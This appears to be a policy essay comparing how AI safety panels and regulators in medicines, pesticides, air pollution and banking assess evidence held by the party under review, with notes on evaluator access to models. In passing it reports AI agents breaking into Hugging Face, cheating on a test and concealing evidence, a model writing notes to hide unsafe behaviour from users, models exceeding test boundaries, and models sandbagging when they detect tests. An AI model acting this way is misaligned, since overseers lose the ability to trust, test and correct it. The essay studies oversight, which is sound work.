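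The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and is ultimately responsible for its content. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities and left issues such as bias, copyright and environmental damage to others, including the UN panel. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior researchers, civil society groups, the government-nominated advisers and the companies reviewed the full draft.

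The report has no formal procedure for dissent like the IPCC's. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any of the governments behind it. Where experts disagree, the report tends to give a range. For example, it says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but it doesn't show a minister how many experts lean towards each outcome. The disclaimer also matters because the chair, Bengio, is an advocate who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

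The General Assembly established the UN panel in August 2025 to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. Military uses are outside its remit. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 whom Secretary-General António Guterres recommended. Members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

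How much say governments should have was contentious in the negotiations. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel and more influence over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed anything that could let governments interfere. The resulting resolution was vague. The UN panel has to write its own rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making, whereas the IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member governments to set them.

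It also had to write them quickly. At the first meeting, on 3 March 2026, Guterres told the members that within a few months they would set their working methods and priorities, form working groups and deliver a substantive assessment (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The assessment was due by a conference of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) met that deadline with a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It described the result as preliminary and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. By comparison, the IPCC's reviewers had three months just to comment on the second draft of the 2021 report.

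In a UN press release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". Forty independent experts had chosen and assessed the evidence, which is valuable, but someone would have to repeat a developer's test or examine the records to verify its result.

The panel must document disagreement as well as consensus. Its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point. A reader can't tell from this which points some members rejected. An official might well want to know whether two members or fifteen doubted the warning that weak risk management may lead to catastrophe.

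The panel has trouble keeping politics out, as Jasanoff would expect. It describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, but McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. The panel's report does stray from that mandate in places. It lists summits, standards bodies and other venues where developers, governments and scientists talk, finds them all partial and ad hoc, and suggests the United Nations as a promising host for something more permanent. That may be good advice, but the panel is itself a UN body, and an honest broker would have compared a few alternatives.

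The two panels also share people besides Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. A government should therefore count agreement between the two panels as somewhat less than two separate opinions.

### The UN panel since July

The panel had said it would publish short thematic briefs between annual reports, and suggested the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, instead dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after the companies had disclosed the break-in. An IPCC report can't respond to an event that quickly. But the brief received less scrutiny than an annual report would, because briefs go through a lighter process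 and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version".

The brief distinguishes an AI system that fails through incompetence from one that competently pursues a goal its users don't want. Making a system more capable tends to fix the first problem but worsen the second. According to quotations in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel saw the incident as a documented example of the second problem, because the agents worked together to cheat on a test and conceal the evidence, a goal nobody had assigned them. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

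Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The invitation is a start, but it gives the panel no right to see any evidence. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. The panel's next annual report will go to a second conference of governments, in New York in May 2027.

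The brief soon attracted the kind of dispute Sarewitz described. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept that the agents broke in but object that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. They argue that it was a failure of corporate oversight and that established liability rules are enough to deal with it. This is a little unfair to the panel, which named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release and listed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response in its brief. But the panel did call misaligned goals the graver concern, and a government that accepts this will probably spend its money on alignment research before liability law.

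This disagreement comes partly from differing values and partly from missing evidence. The division of blame between OpenAI's training method and its management depends on whether the training rewarded cheating, whether staff knew the test environment was leaky, and whether anyone suggested fixing it. Most of that evidence is in OpenAI's training records and internal messages, so neither the panel nor its critics can settle the matter from published sources. Sarewitz's objection is therefore weaker here than in a dispute where everyone has already seen the evidence.

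### Where the panels' evidence comes from

The IPCC's conclusions are strong largely because many separate lines of evidence support them. Different institutions measure temperature with weather stations, satellites, ocean floats and ice cores, and if one record is wrong, the others tend to expose the error.

Suppose each of five studies has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a safeguard works. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five repeat one developer's figure, the chance is still 1 in 5. A panel that counts papers without tracing their sources could mistake one repeated figure for five independent findings.

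Companies have held private evidence about the climate as well. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) that Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming accurately from the late 1970s. University and government scientists reached the same results without Exxon's files because they could study the same atmosphere. Outside researchers can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer allows it.

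The IPCC may use industry and campaign reports as well as peer-reviewed papers, provided its authors assess the reports' quality and make copies available to reviewers. In 2007, it wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date it had taken from a report by the campaign group WWF. Glaciologists objected, people traced the claim to its source, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. If an AI panel copies a mistaken score from a developer's model report, readers can trace the score to that report but may well be unable to trace it any further.

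The UN panel knows it has this problem. It observes in its July report that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own safety, that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that assurance therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in their paper *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence, such as benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling. They say the panel can't call developers' self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on it without explaining how it corrects for the problem. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed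 the panel.

Of the examples given, the doubling time supports the charge least. The panel's figure of four to seven months matches the findings of METR, a research non-profit that runs the tests itself. METR needs developers to make their models available, so "developer-adjacent" may be defensible, but outsiders can repeat much of this work on commercially available models.

Benchmarks are a better example. The panel's chart of rising scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some tests itself and collects other results from elsewhere. One of the chart's three lines shows the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rising from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath to be created and has had access to most of the questions and answers. This doesn't mean OpenAI used that access to raise its models' scores, and there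 is plenty of other evidence of progress in mathematics. But readers should know about OpenAI's role, and the chart's caption gives only Epoch AI as the source.

The charge fits best where the developer is the only source. The panel's 386 references include a blog post by Google's chief executive and Anthropic's account of a cyber espionage campaign that used its Claude model. Anthropic's account may be accurate, but only Anthropic could see most of what happened. The panel cites it to support the point that criminals could use openly released models to generate malicious software. It's odd evidence for that point, because Claude is a closed model, which people can use only through Anthropic or its partners.

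The critics also found it unclear whether governments filter the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel had already stated on its website that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and according to the July report, its members had full discretion over the report's content. The critics' call for fuller disclosure of members' interests and donors' terms is separate from the question of where the evidence comes from.

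Neither of those statements deals with developers' evidence. The best defence of the panel is that its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and much of the research on frontier models comes from developers or depends on them. If the panel left all of this out, governments would know less. It can also use evidence while warning that it is imperfect without being hypocritical, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug on the strength of the manufacturer's trials.

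This defence answers the accusation of inconsistency but not the critics' practical demand. They want the panel to publish how it assesses evidence and reaches conclusions, and to show competing views with some indication of how strong the evidence is for each. The panel could do most of this without any access to developers. Next to each important claim, it could state who produced the evidence, what interest they had in the result, and who has checked it, which would take one sentence for FrontierMath.

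A developer gains from a high score in mathematics but may lose from a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, so a panel should be more wary of an impressive mathematics result than of an admission that a model is dangerous. This rule needs care, since a frightening result can also help sell a product by making it look powerful.

The panel had better evidence for its September brief, which reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August after its own investigation of the agents' behaviour, which it could hardly have carried out without OpenAI's cooperation. A panel with no access of its own can therefore benefit from someone else's access, as long as the findings are public.

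### What a panel can do without access

Expert panels are at their best when assessing the effects of AI in the world, because developers don't control most of that evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares two studies of employment. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel infers that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The studies also covered different groups of workers, which may explain part of the gap, but any economist can check this. The panel also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides", errors that anyone could discover without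 access to a developer's files.

A panel can also assess methods without seeing the results they produced. Published research shows that some models can recognise when they are being tested and could hold back in tests of dangerous abilities. The panel can therefore conclude that a reassuring pre-release test deserves less trust than it used to, unless the testers checked for this behaviour. A minister can apply that conclusion to a developer's test report even if the panel has never read it.

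Panels could do more to explain why evidence is missing. The UN panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse biology and chemistry, which it calls "poorly understood". Some of that uncertainty is scientific, because nobody knows how well a test score predicts what a novice could do in a real laboratory. But developers also hold test results and records of attempted misuse that they haven't published. If the panel separated the scientific gaps from the unpublished evidence, governments could see where to fund research and where to ask a company for information. The panel could also name the document or test that would change its mind, and pass the question to a public institute or evaluator that can get access to the company's evidence.

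The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. For countries with no other source of advice, a common account that scientists from their own region helped to write provides a basis for questioning what companies and more powerful governments tell them.

Still, none of them can learn from such an account whether a particular unreleased model is safe. The UN panel wants rigorous independent testing for that purpose, like the testing of medicines and aircraft, where the company under review also starts with most of the evidence.

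## How other fields assess evidence held by the party under review

A drug company knows far more about its new drug than the regulator that decides whether to approve it. Pesticide makers and banks have a similar advantage over the officials who supervise them, and governments have spent decades trying to reduce it. In one air pollution research case, a university held the data and industry wanted to see them.

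### Medicines and the Tamiflu reports

Companies run or pay for most trials of their own drugs. They write up each trial in a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages and covers the plan, methods and results in far more detail than a journal article. To sell the drug, a company must send its evidence to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), EU law required companies to disclose abandoned trials as well as completed ones, and the European Commission could fine them up to 5% of their EU turnover for breaking the disclosure rules. A company that sends too little evidence also risks being refused approval, which may well cost it more than a fine.

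The FDA received data on individual patients and could rerun the company's analysis. The EMA normally received only the parts of each report that described the methods and results, although it could demand the rest at 48 hours' notice.

This difference mattered for the flu drug Tamiflu, which governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Britain alone bought nearly 40 million units for £424 million. Much of the case for stockpiling came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials and found that the drug more than halved both hospital admissions and chest infections that needed antibiotics. Roche, which makes Tamiflu, had paid for the trials and the paper, and employed some of the paper's authors.

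Jefferson and Doshi (2014) describe in *Multisystem failure* how they and their colleagues tried to check this for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence and had accepted the claim in 2006. In 2009 a reader pointed out that only two of the ten trials had been published. The reviewers asked the paper's authors for the data, but the authors said they didn't have them and sent the reviewers to Roche.

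Roche offered a confidentiality agreement that would have stopped the reviewers from revealing even that the agreement existed. They refused to sign. That December Roche publicly promised the full reports within days, but the 3,195 pages it sent contained no complete report. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) lists the reasons Roche gave for not sending more: another team was doing a similar analysis, the reviewers might not be independent, they already had all the detail they needed, and examining such things was the regulators' job anyway.

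The EMA, however, could not do that job fully. In 2011 it responded to a freedom of information request from the reviewers with over 20,000 pages from 16 trials, but only one of the reports was complete. It lacked the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never explicitly asked for them.

The reviewers had no legal power over Roche, so they and the medical journal BMJ turned to publicity, and the BMJ began publishing their correspondence with the company and the agencies. In 2013 GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug called Relenza, dropped its demand for a contract and sent the reports of 30 trials. Roche then released 77 reports, which had taken the reviewers three and a half years to obtain.

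Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, analysed 46 trials of Tamiflu and Relenza with about 24,000 participants. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no statistically significant effect on hospital admissions. The best estimate was one or two fewer admissions per 1,000 adults treated, but the data were compatible with anything from nine fewer to eight more. Tamiflu also caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated.

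The evidence on pneumonia was less clear. Tamiflu seemed to prevent one case for every 100 adults treated, but none of the trials had defined pneumonia and most relied on what patients reported. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Cochrane had said in 2006 that Tamiflu reduced complications, but now said that the question was unresolved by the trials. Someone who read only a short journal article might never have learned that the trials had not defined pneumonia.

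The full reports did not end the argument. Roche's *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014) cited 100 regulators' decisions in the drug's favour. Peter Openshaw, a specialist in respiratory infection, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane Review on Tamiflu and Relenza* that the review added little to Cochrane's earlier conclusions. Others disliked that Cochrane had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by a Roche grant, that found a benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed infection.

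Newer studies support both sides. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 trials of patients with confirmed flu and again found no significant reduction in admissions. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found fewer deaths among hospital patients who received the drug early, though it was not a randomised trial. People now argue about which patients benefit and how to analyse the trials, and anyone can take part because Cochrane put all 107 reports online.

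Britain may still have been right to stockpile. The National Audit Office thought a stockpile was probably justified even on a cautious view of the drug. But in its modelling the government had assumed, partly on the basis of unpublished evidence, that antivirals would cut hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%.

Britain's NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for, also had an interest in the trials but had less power than the regulator. It could not compel a company to hand over trial reports, and relied on a declaration signed by the company's UK medical director, who might not know about trials in other countries. Germany's equivalent had also received incomplete files. Since 2011, German law has required companies to submit a list of all the trials they sponsored, with all the reports, and a company that leaves something out gets a negative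 assessment.

The EMA has since started publishing clinical reports itself after it decides on a drug. It suspended publication for almost everything except COVID-19 medicines in the early 2020s and resumed with new active substances from September 2023, according to its *Clinical data publication*. The suspension suggests that a regulator short of staff can cut publication before approvals.

### Pesticides and the glyphosate dispute

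Companies also pay for most of the safety studies on their own pesticides. In the EU, a company that wants approval for an active substance sends its studies to one member state, which drafts an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then reviews the draft with the other member states. The European Commission proposes a decision, and national governments vote on it. EFSA and the national officials can read the full studies, but for a long time the public could read little more than summaries.

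This secrecy became a political problem with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

IARC and EFSA assessed slightly different things. IARC looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, and used only publicly available evidence. EFSA assessed the pure substance and used unpublished company studies that IARC didn't have. IARC also gave weight to signs that tumours in mice became more common as the dose rose, while EFSA thought the tumours were within the normal range for untreated mice.

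Outsiders needed the company studies to judge which reading was better. Members of the European Parliament asked for them, EFSA withheld parts, and in March 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold them. Critics had also found that the German institute behind the draft assessment had copied long passages about the published research from the companies' application. The institute replied that this was normal practice and that it used such text only after checking it, but even if it did, readers couldn't tell the company's judgement from the regulator's.

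More than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for assessments based only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU responded with a more limited measure, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which left companies in charge of their studies but made it harder for them to hide any.

Since March 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an application must tell the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. EU laboratories must also report the study, so EFSA can compare the two notices. When the company applies, it must submit every relevant study on the list or justify leaving it out. Under EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023), the member state in charge checks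 and enforces this. If the company used a study it had not notified, without a good reason, the application is invalid. The company can notify the study and apply again, but as a penalty, officials wait six months before assessing the new application.

EFSA now publishes the studies early in the process, apart from confidential details. The Commission can also ask EFSA to commission its own study when there is serious controversy.

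In 2023, the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén compared the studies that companies had given American and European authorities on whether pesticides harm the developing brain. Companies had not disclosed to the EU 26% of the 35 studies that US authorities had, according to the trade magazine Food Safety. The researchers saw an actual or potential effect on regulation in seven cases. They could identify the undisclosed studies only because another regulator had the files.

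The companies disputed the charge that they had withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators. Bayer said it had submitted everything the rules required at the time and that the studies would not have changed the assessment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*. In 2023, Nissan Chemical submitted a study to the EU that it had completed in 2007. PAN Europe complained in *EU citizens are not protected against neurotoxic effects of pesticides* that the companies had faced no legal or financial consequences.

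The new rules still leave room for this. They cover studies meant to support an EU application. CLE (2022), the pesticide industry's European association, notes that a company may legitimately notify a study late because it originally had no plans to use it in the EU. An official would have trouble telling a real change of plan from an excuse. A list of studies also could not have settled how EFSA and IARC should interpret mouse tumours. The EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023, and the argument has continued.

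### Air pollution and the Six Cities data

In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on a study that had followed the health of 8,111 adults in six American cities for over a decade. They adjusted for smoking, weight, exposure at work and other risks, and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, according to *Particulate Matter Air Pollution*. The most likely cause was fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs.

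The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied heavily on this study, and on a larger one using American Cancer Society data, when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. The limits would be expensive, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and refused, and nobody had a clear legal right to the data.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed instead to let the Health Effects Institute organise a reanalysis. The EPA and vehicle makers fund the institute in roughly equal shares, so neither side could easily dismiss it as controlled by the other. The institute appointed an expert panel, which chose a team of outside researchers led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential data and worked in two stages.

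It began by checking the data against a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeating Harvard's calculation. It found some errors, such as missing follow-up time for some participants, but they hardly affected the result, which changed from Harvard's 26% to 28%.

The team then tested the result with different statistical models and with possible explanations that the original researchers had not considered, including other pollutants and local income and unemployment. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that these social and economic conditions did not explain the link in the American Cancer Society data. However, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and the link with fine particles was stronger among people with less education.

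The institute published the reanalysis in 2000, with a commentary by a separate review committee, but the data stayed confidential. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) added 11 years of follow-up and again found the association. A congressional committee still subpoenaed the EPA for the data in 2013, and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not public. A federal court threw the rule out within weeks.

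### Banks and their resident examiners

American banks produce their own accounts, risk models and internal reports, and federal examiners have a legal right to inspect them. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on the premises all year. They can read internal documents and question staff, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find a problem, their agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers. The agency keeps most of its findings secret, partly because bad news about a bank can make depositors rush to withdraw their money.

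After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the biggest banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential, so they looked less aggressively for problems and did not press hard when they found them. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that regulators come to see things as the regulated company does. Staff were also reluctant to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus slowed and softened decisions.

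A 2011 Senate inquiry into Washington Mutual, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history, found that the bank's main regulator had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies over five years but did little to make the bank correct them. The bank's fees made up more than a tenth of that regulator's revenue. The 2011 majority report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators in general had enough power to protect the financial system and chose not to use it.

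Examiners can also fail to notice that information has stopped coming. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades run from its London office. According to a later Senate inquiry, the regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. The bank's regular reports left out the trading unit's results in the first months of that year, and the regulator did not ask about them until April.

### The arrangements compared

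| | Medicines | Pesticides (EU) | Six Cities | Banks (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The company, which runs or funds the trials | The company, which pays laboratories | University researchers | The bank |
| Who may demand it? | Regulators; in Germany, also the body that assesses a drug's benefits | The member state in charge and EFSA | Nobody clearly; Harvard agreed to share | Examiners |
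| Who sees the raw data? | The FDA routinely; the EMA on request | National officials and EFSA | The reanalysis team | Examiners |
| What does the public see? | Regulators' assessments and, for some drugs, clinical reports | The studies, apart from confidential details | The reanalysis, but not the data | Very little |
| What happens on refusal? | No approval, or a fine | The application stalls | The study loses credibility | Orders, fines or prosecution, if the regulator acts |

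The power to compel evidence achieved less than one might expect. Bank examiners had the most power and the fullest access of anyone in the table, yet they let serious problems continue. The Health Effects Institute could not compel anyone, but it produced a reanalysis that both the EPA and much of industry had reason to take seriously.

The default outcome if the assessor does nothing seems to matter more. A new drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a company that withholds evidence delays its own approval. A bank is already open and stays open unless somebody intervenes, so an examiner with doubts has to start a dispute that they could avoid by deferring to the bank. Medicines regulators face the same difficulty after approval. In 2012, British inspectors found that Roche had not fully reported safety data on 46 already authorised medicines. The EMA began proceedings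 against Roche, but the drugs stayed on sale because there was no immediate safety concern.

Raw data probably helped too. The FDA, which had the fullest files, concluded that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent complications, and told Roche in 2000 that a promotional claim that it did was false or misleading. The EMA, which had partial files, accepted that the drug reduced complications. But this is only one drug, and the FDA also had more capacity to do its own analysis. In the Six Cities case, the reanalysis team could not have found the missing follow-up time without the records.

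The effect of joint funding is harder to judge. It helped make the Health Effects Institute acceptable to people who distrusted each other, but so did the expert panel and the outside team, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is better evidence that it matters who pays an assessor.

In almost every field, assessors failed to notice that evidence was missing, such as the full reports of 15 Tamiflu trials, a quarter of the brain studies or a trading unit's results. A list of the evidence that ought to exist would have helped each of them, and making one takes much less work than reading all the evidence.

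Sound findings also failed to change decisions. The FDA's doubts about Tamiflu were on the drug's label while another American agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was telling people that it could reduce complications. Washington Mutual's regulator had documented the bank's problems. An assessor with full access and good judgement may still have no effect on a decision that someone else makes.

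### Would these arrangements work for AI?

Regulating AI like medicines is attractive because the developer would have to convince the regulator. But in most countries a developer needs no approval to release a model, so the government has no application to reject. A few AI laws require some disclosure. A government could still apply the German rule as a customer, by refusing to buy a model whose developer won't list all its safety tests. But governments buy a smaller share of AI than the National Health Service does of British medicines, so developers would find the threat easier to ignore.

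A more basic problem is that AI systems can change faster than a regulator can review them. The EMA's scientific evaluation of a drug can take up to 210 days, not counting pauses, but the drug stays the same throughout. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters and tools in an afternoon. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that they expire automatically when the conditions they rest on change. A regulator could likewise approve a model together with its safeguards and require a new review when either changed substantially, but it would then have to decide, perhaps several times a month, whether a change was substantial.

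Medicines regulators also have an established method, the randomised trial, and an agreed format for reporting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A regulator that had to approve or reject models using today's tests might block safe models and approve dangerous ones. The counterargument is that methods improve when approval depends on them. In 1962, when many drug trials were poor, American law began to require proof that drugs worked, which gave companies a reason to run better trials. Such a requirement does not guarantee sound trials, however, since those for Tamiflu were randomised but did not define pneumonia.

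A register of tests, like the one for pesticides, could be introduced sooner for AI. It doesn't require agreement on which test is best, and it doesn't reveal dangerous details if it records only the subject, the model version, the tester and the dates. However, a toxicity study is a large, separate project, while a developer may run automated tests on every checkpoint. A register of all of them would be useless, so it would have to cover only the tests that inform a release decision. A developer could then leave out an awkward test by calling it exploratory, much as a pesticide company can say that a study was for another market. Public institutes in different countries could catch some of these omissions by comparing what a developer had told each of them, as Mie and Rudén did with pesticides.

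The method used in the Six Cities reanalysis suits claims that depend on confidential records. For example, a developer might claim that its model does not help novices with laboratory work, based on a trial in which only some participants had the model. Without needing a copy of the model, an outside team could compare the scores with the recordings, regrade a sample and check whether the result holds when failures are counted differently. It would then publish its conclusions without the sensitive details.

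But a leak would be worse in AI. Harvard was protecting its participants' privacy, whereas a stolen model could endanger many other people, and nobody could get it back. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but only those members could check the material.

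Harvard believed its result and wanted it confirmed, so it had a reason to cooperate, whereas a developer that suspects its safety claim is weak has a reason to refuse. A voluntary scheme will therefore tend to attract the developers with the least to hide. Three years was acceptable for a study that would guide air quality rules for decades, but it is too long for assessing a single AI model.

Bank examination is best suited to constant change because examiners are always on site. They can also see what a company does internally, which tests of a released product cannot show. Anthropic has used the comparison with bank examination to argue for embedded evaluators. One argument for keeping findings secret is weaker in AI because a developer has no depositors who might panic, so evaluators could publish more of their findings.

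Bank examiners have access by law, and they deferred to the banks even though the banks could not dismiss them. Outside evaluators usually get access to an AI company through a private contract. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts and that developers can influence what evaluators publish. An evaluator who wants the contract renewed has more reason to defer than a bank examiner did. Some precautions would help and take little effort. The evaluator could rotate its staff, have colleagues who never work at the company review their conclusions, and publish a list of what it requested but did not receive. It could also refuse restrictive terms, as Cochrane's reviewers did when they rejected an agreement that would have prevented them from disclosing what Roche was withholding.

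## Access granted by the developer

An outside evaluator can usually see a developer's non-public evidence only if the developer agrees to show it. The two sides have to settle which models the evaluator can test, which files it can read, which employees it can question and how long it has. A developer can give broad access in one of these areas and little in the others.

METR (2026) lists what OpenAI gave it to test GPT-5.6 Sol that June: access over the internet to the finished model and a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, a set-up guide, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR could find out for itself what the model did in its tests, but it had no comparable way to check the questionnaire answers. METR also disclosed at the top of its write-up that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

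In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The companies' terms differ a good deal, which affects what each evaluator can conclude.

### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed guide to what evaluators can ask for. It begins with an evaluator who has no access before release and must test the released product. This evaluator can learn what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. But safeguards may hide what the model is capable of, limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics, and any dangerous capability the evaluator finds is already available to customers.

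With "black-box" access, the evaluator can question the model before release and read its answers, but can't look inside it. The developer may supply a copy with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing such a copy shows what the model can do, but not how well the released version is protected. The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests run by two outside partners.

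Black-box access sometimes includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model fails a virology question, this reasoning may show that it could have answered correctly but deliberately withheld the answer. Reasoning with no sign of withholding is weaker evidence that the model was unable to answer, because the chain of thought may not include everything that influenced the response.

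"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. With millions of users, the model would give that answer fairly often, but an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is without having to see it, provided she knows what wording to look for.

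"White-box" access is full access to a model, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). An evaluator can use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals and see what someone who stole the model could do with it. Activations might reveal that a model has recognised a test, even if its output doesn't mention this. However, nobody can yet read activations well enough to certify that a model has no hidden aims, even when a search finds none.

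Deeper access carries risks for the developer. For example, a rival could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks by giving evaluators deeper access through a controlled interface, without a copy of the model, and by borrowing precautions such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms from other industries.

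### Information, people and time

Complete access to a finished model does not show how the model was made or how it behaved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, started to write notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this itself, but an evaluator who tested only the final version might never have found out.

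Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The paper is still right that many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its models, which no test of a model alone can show.

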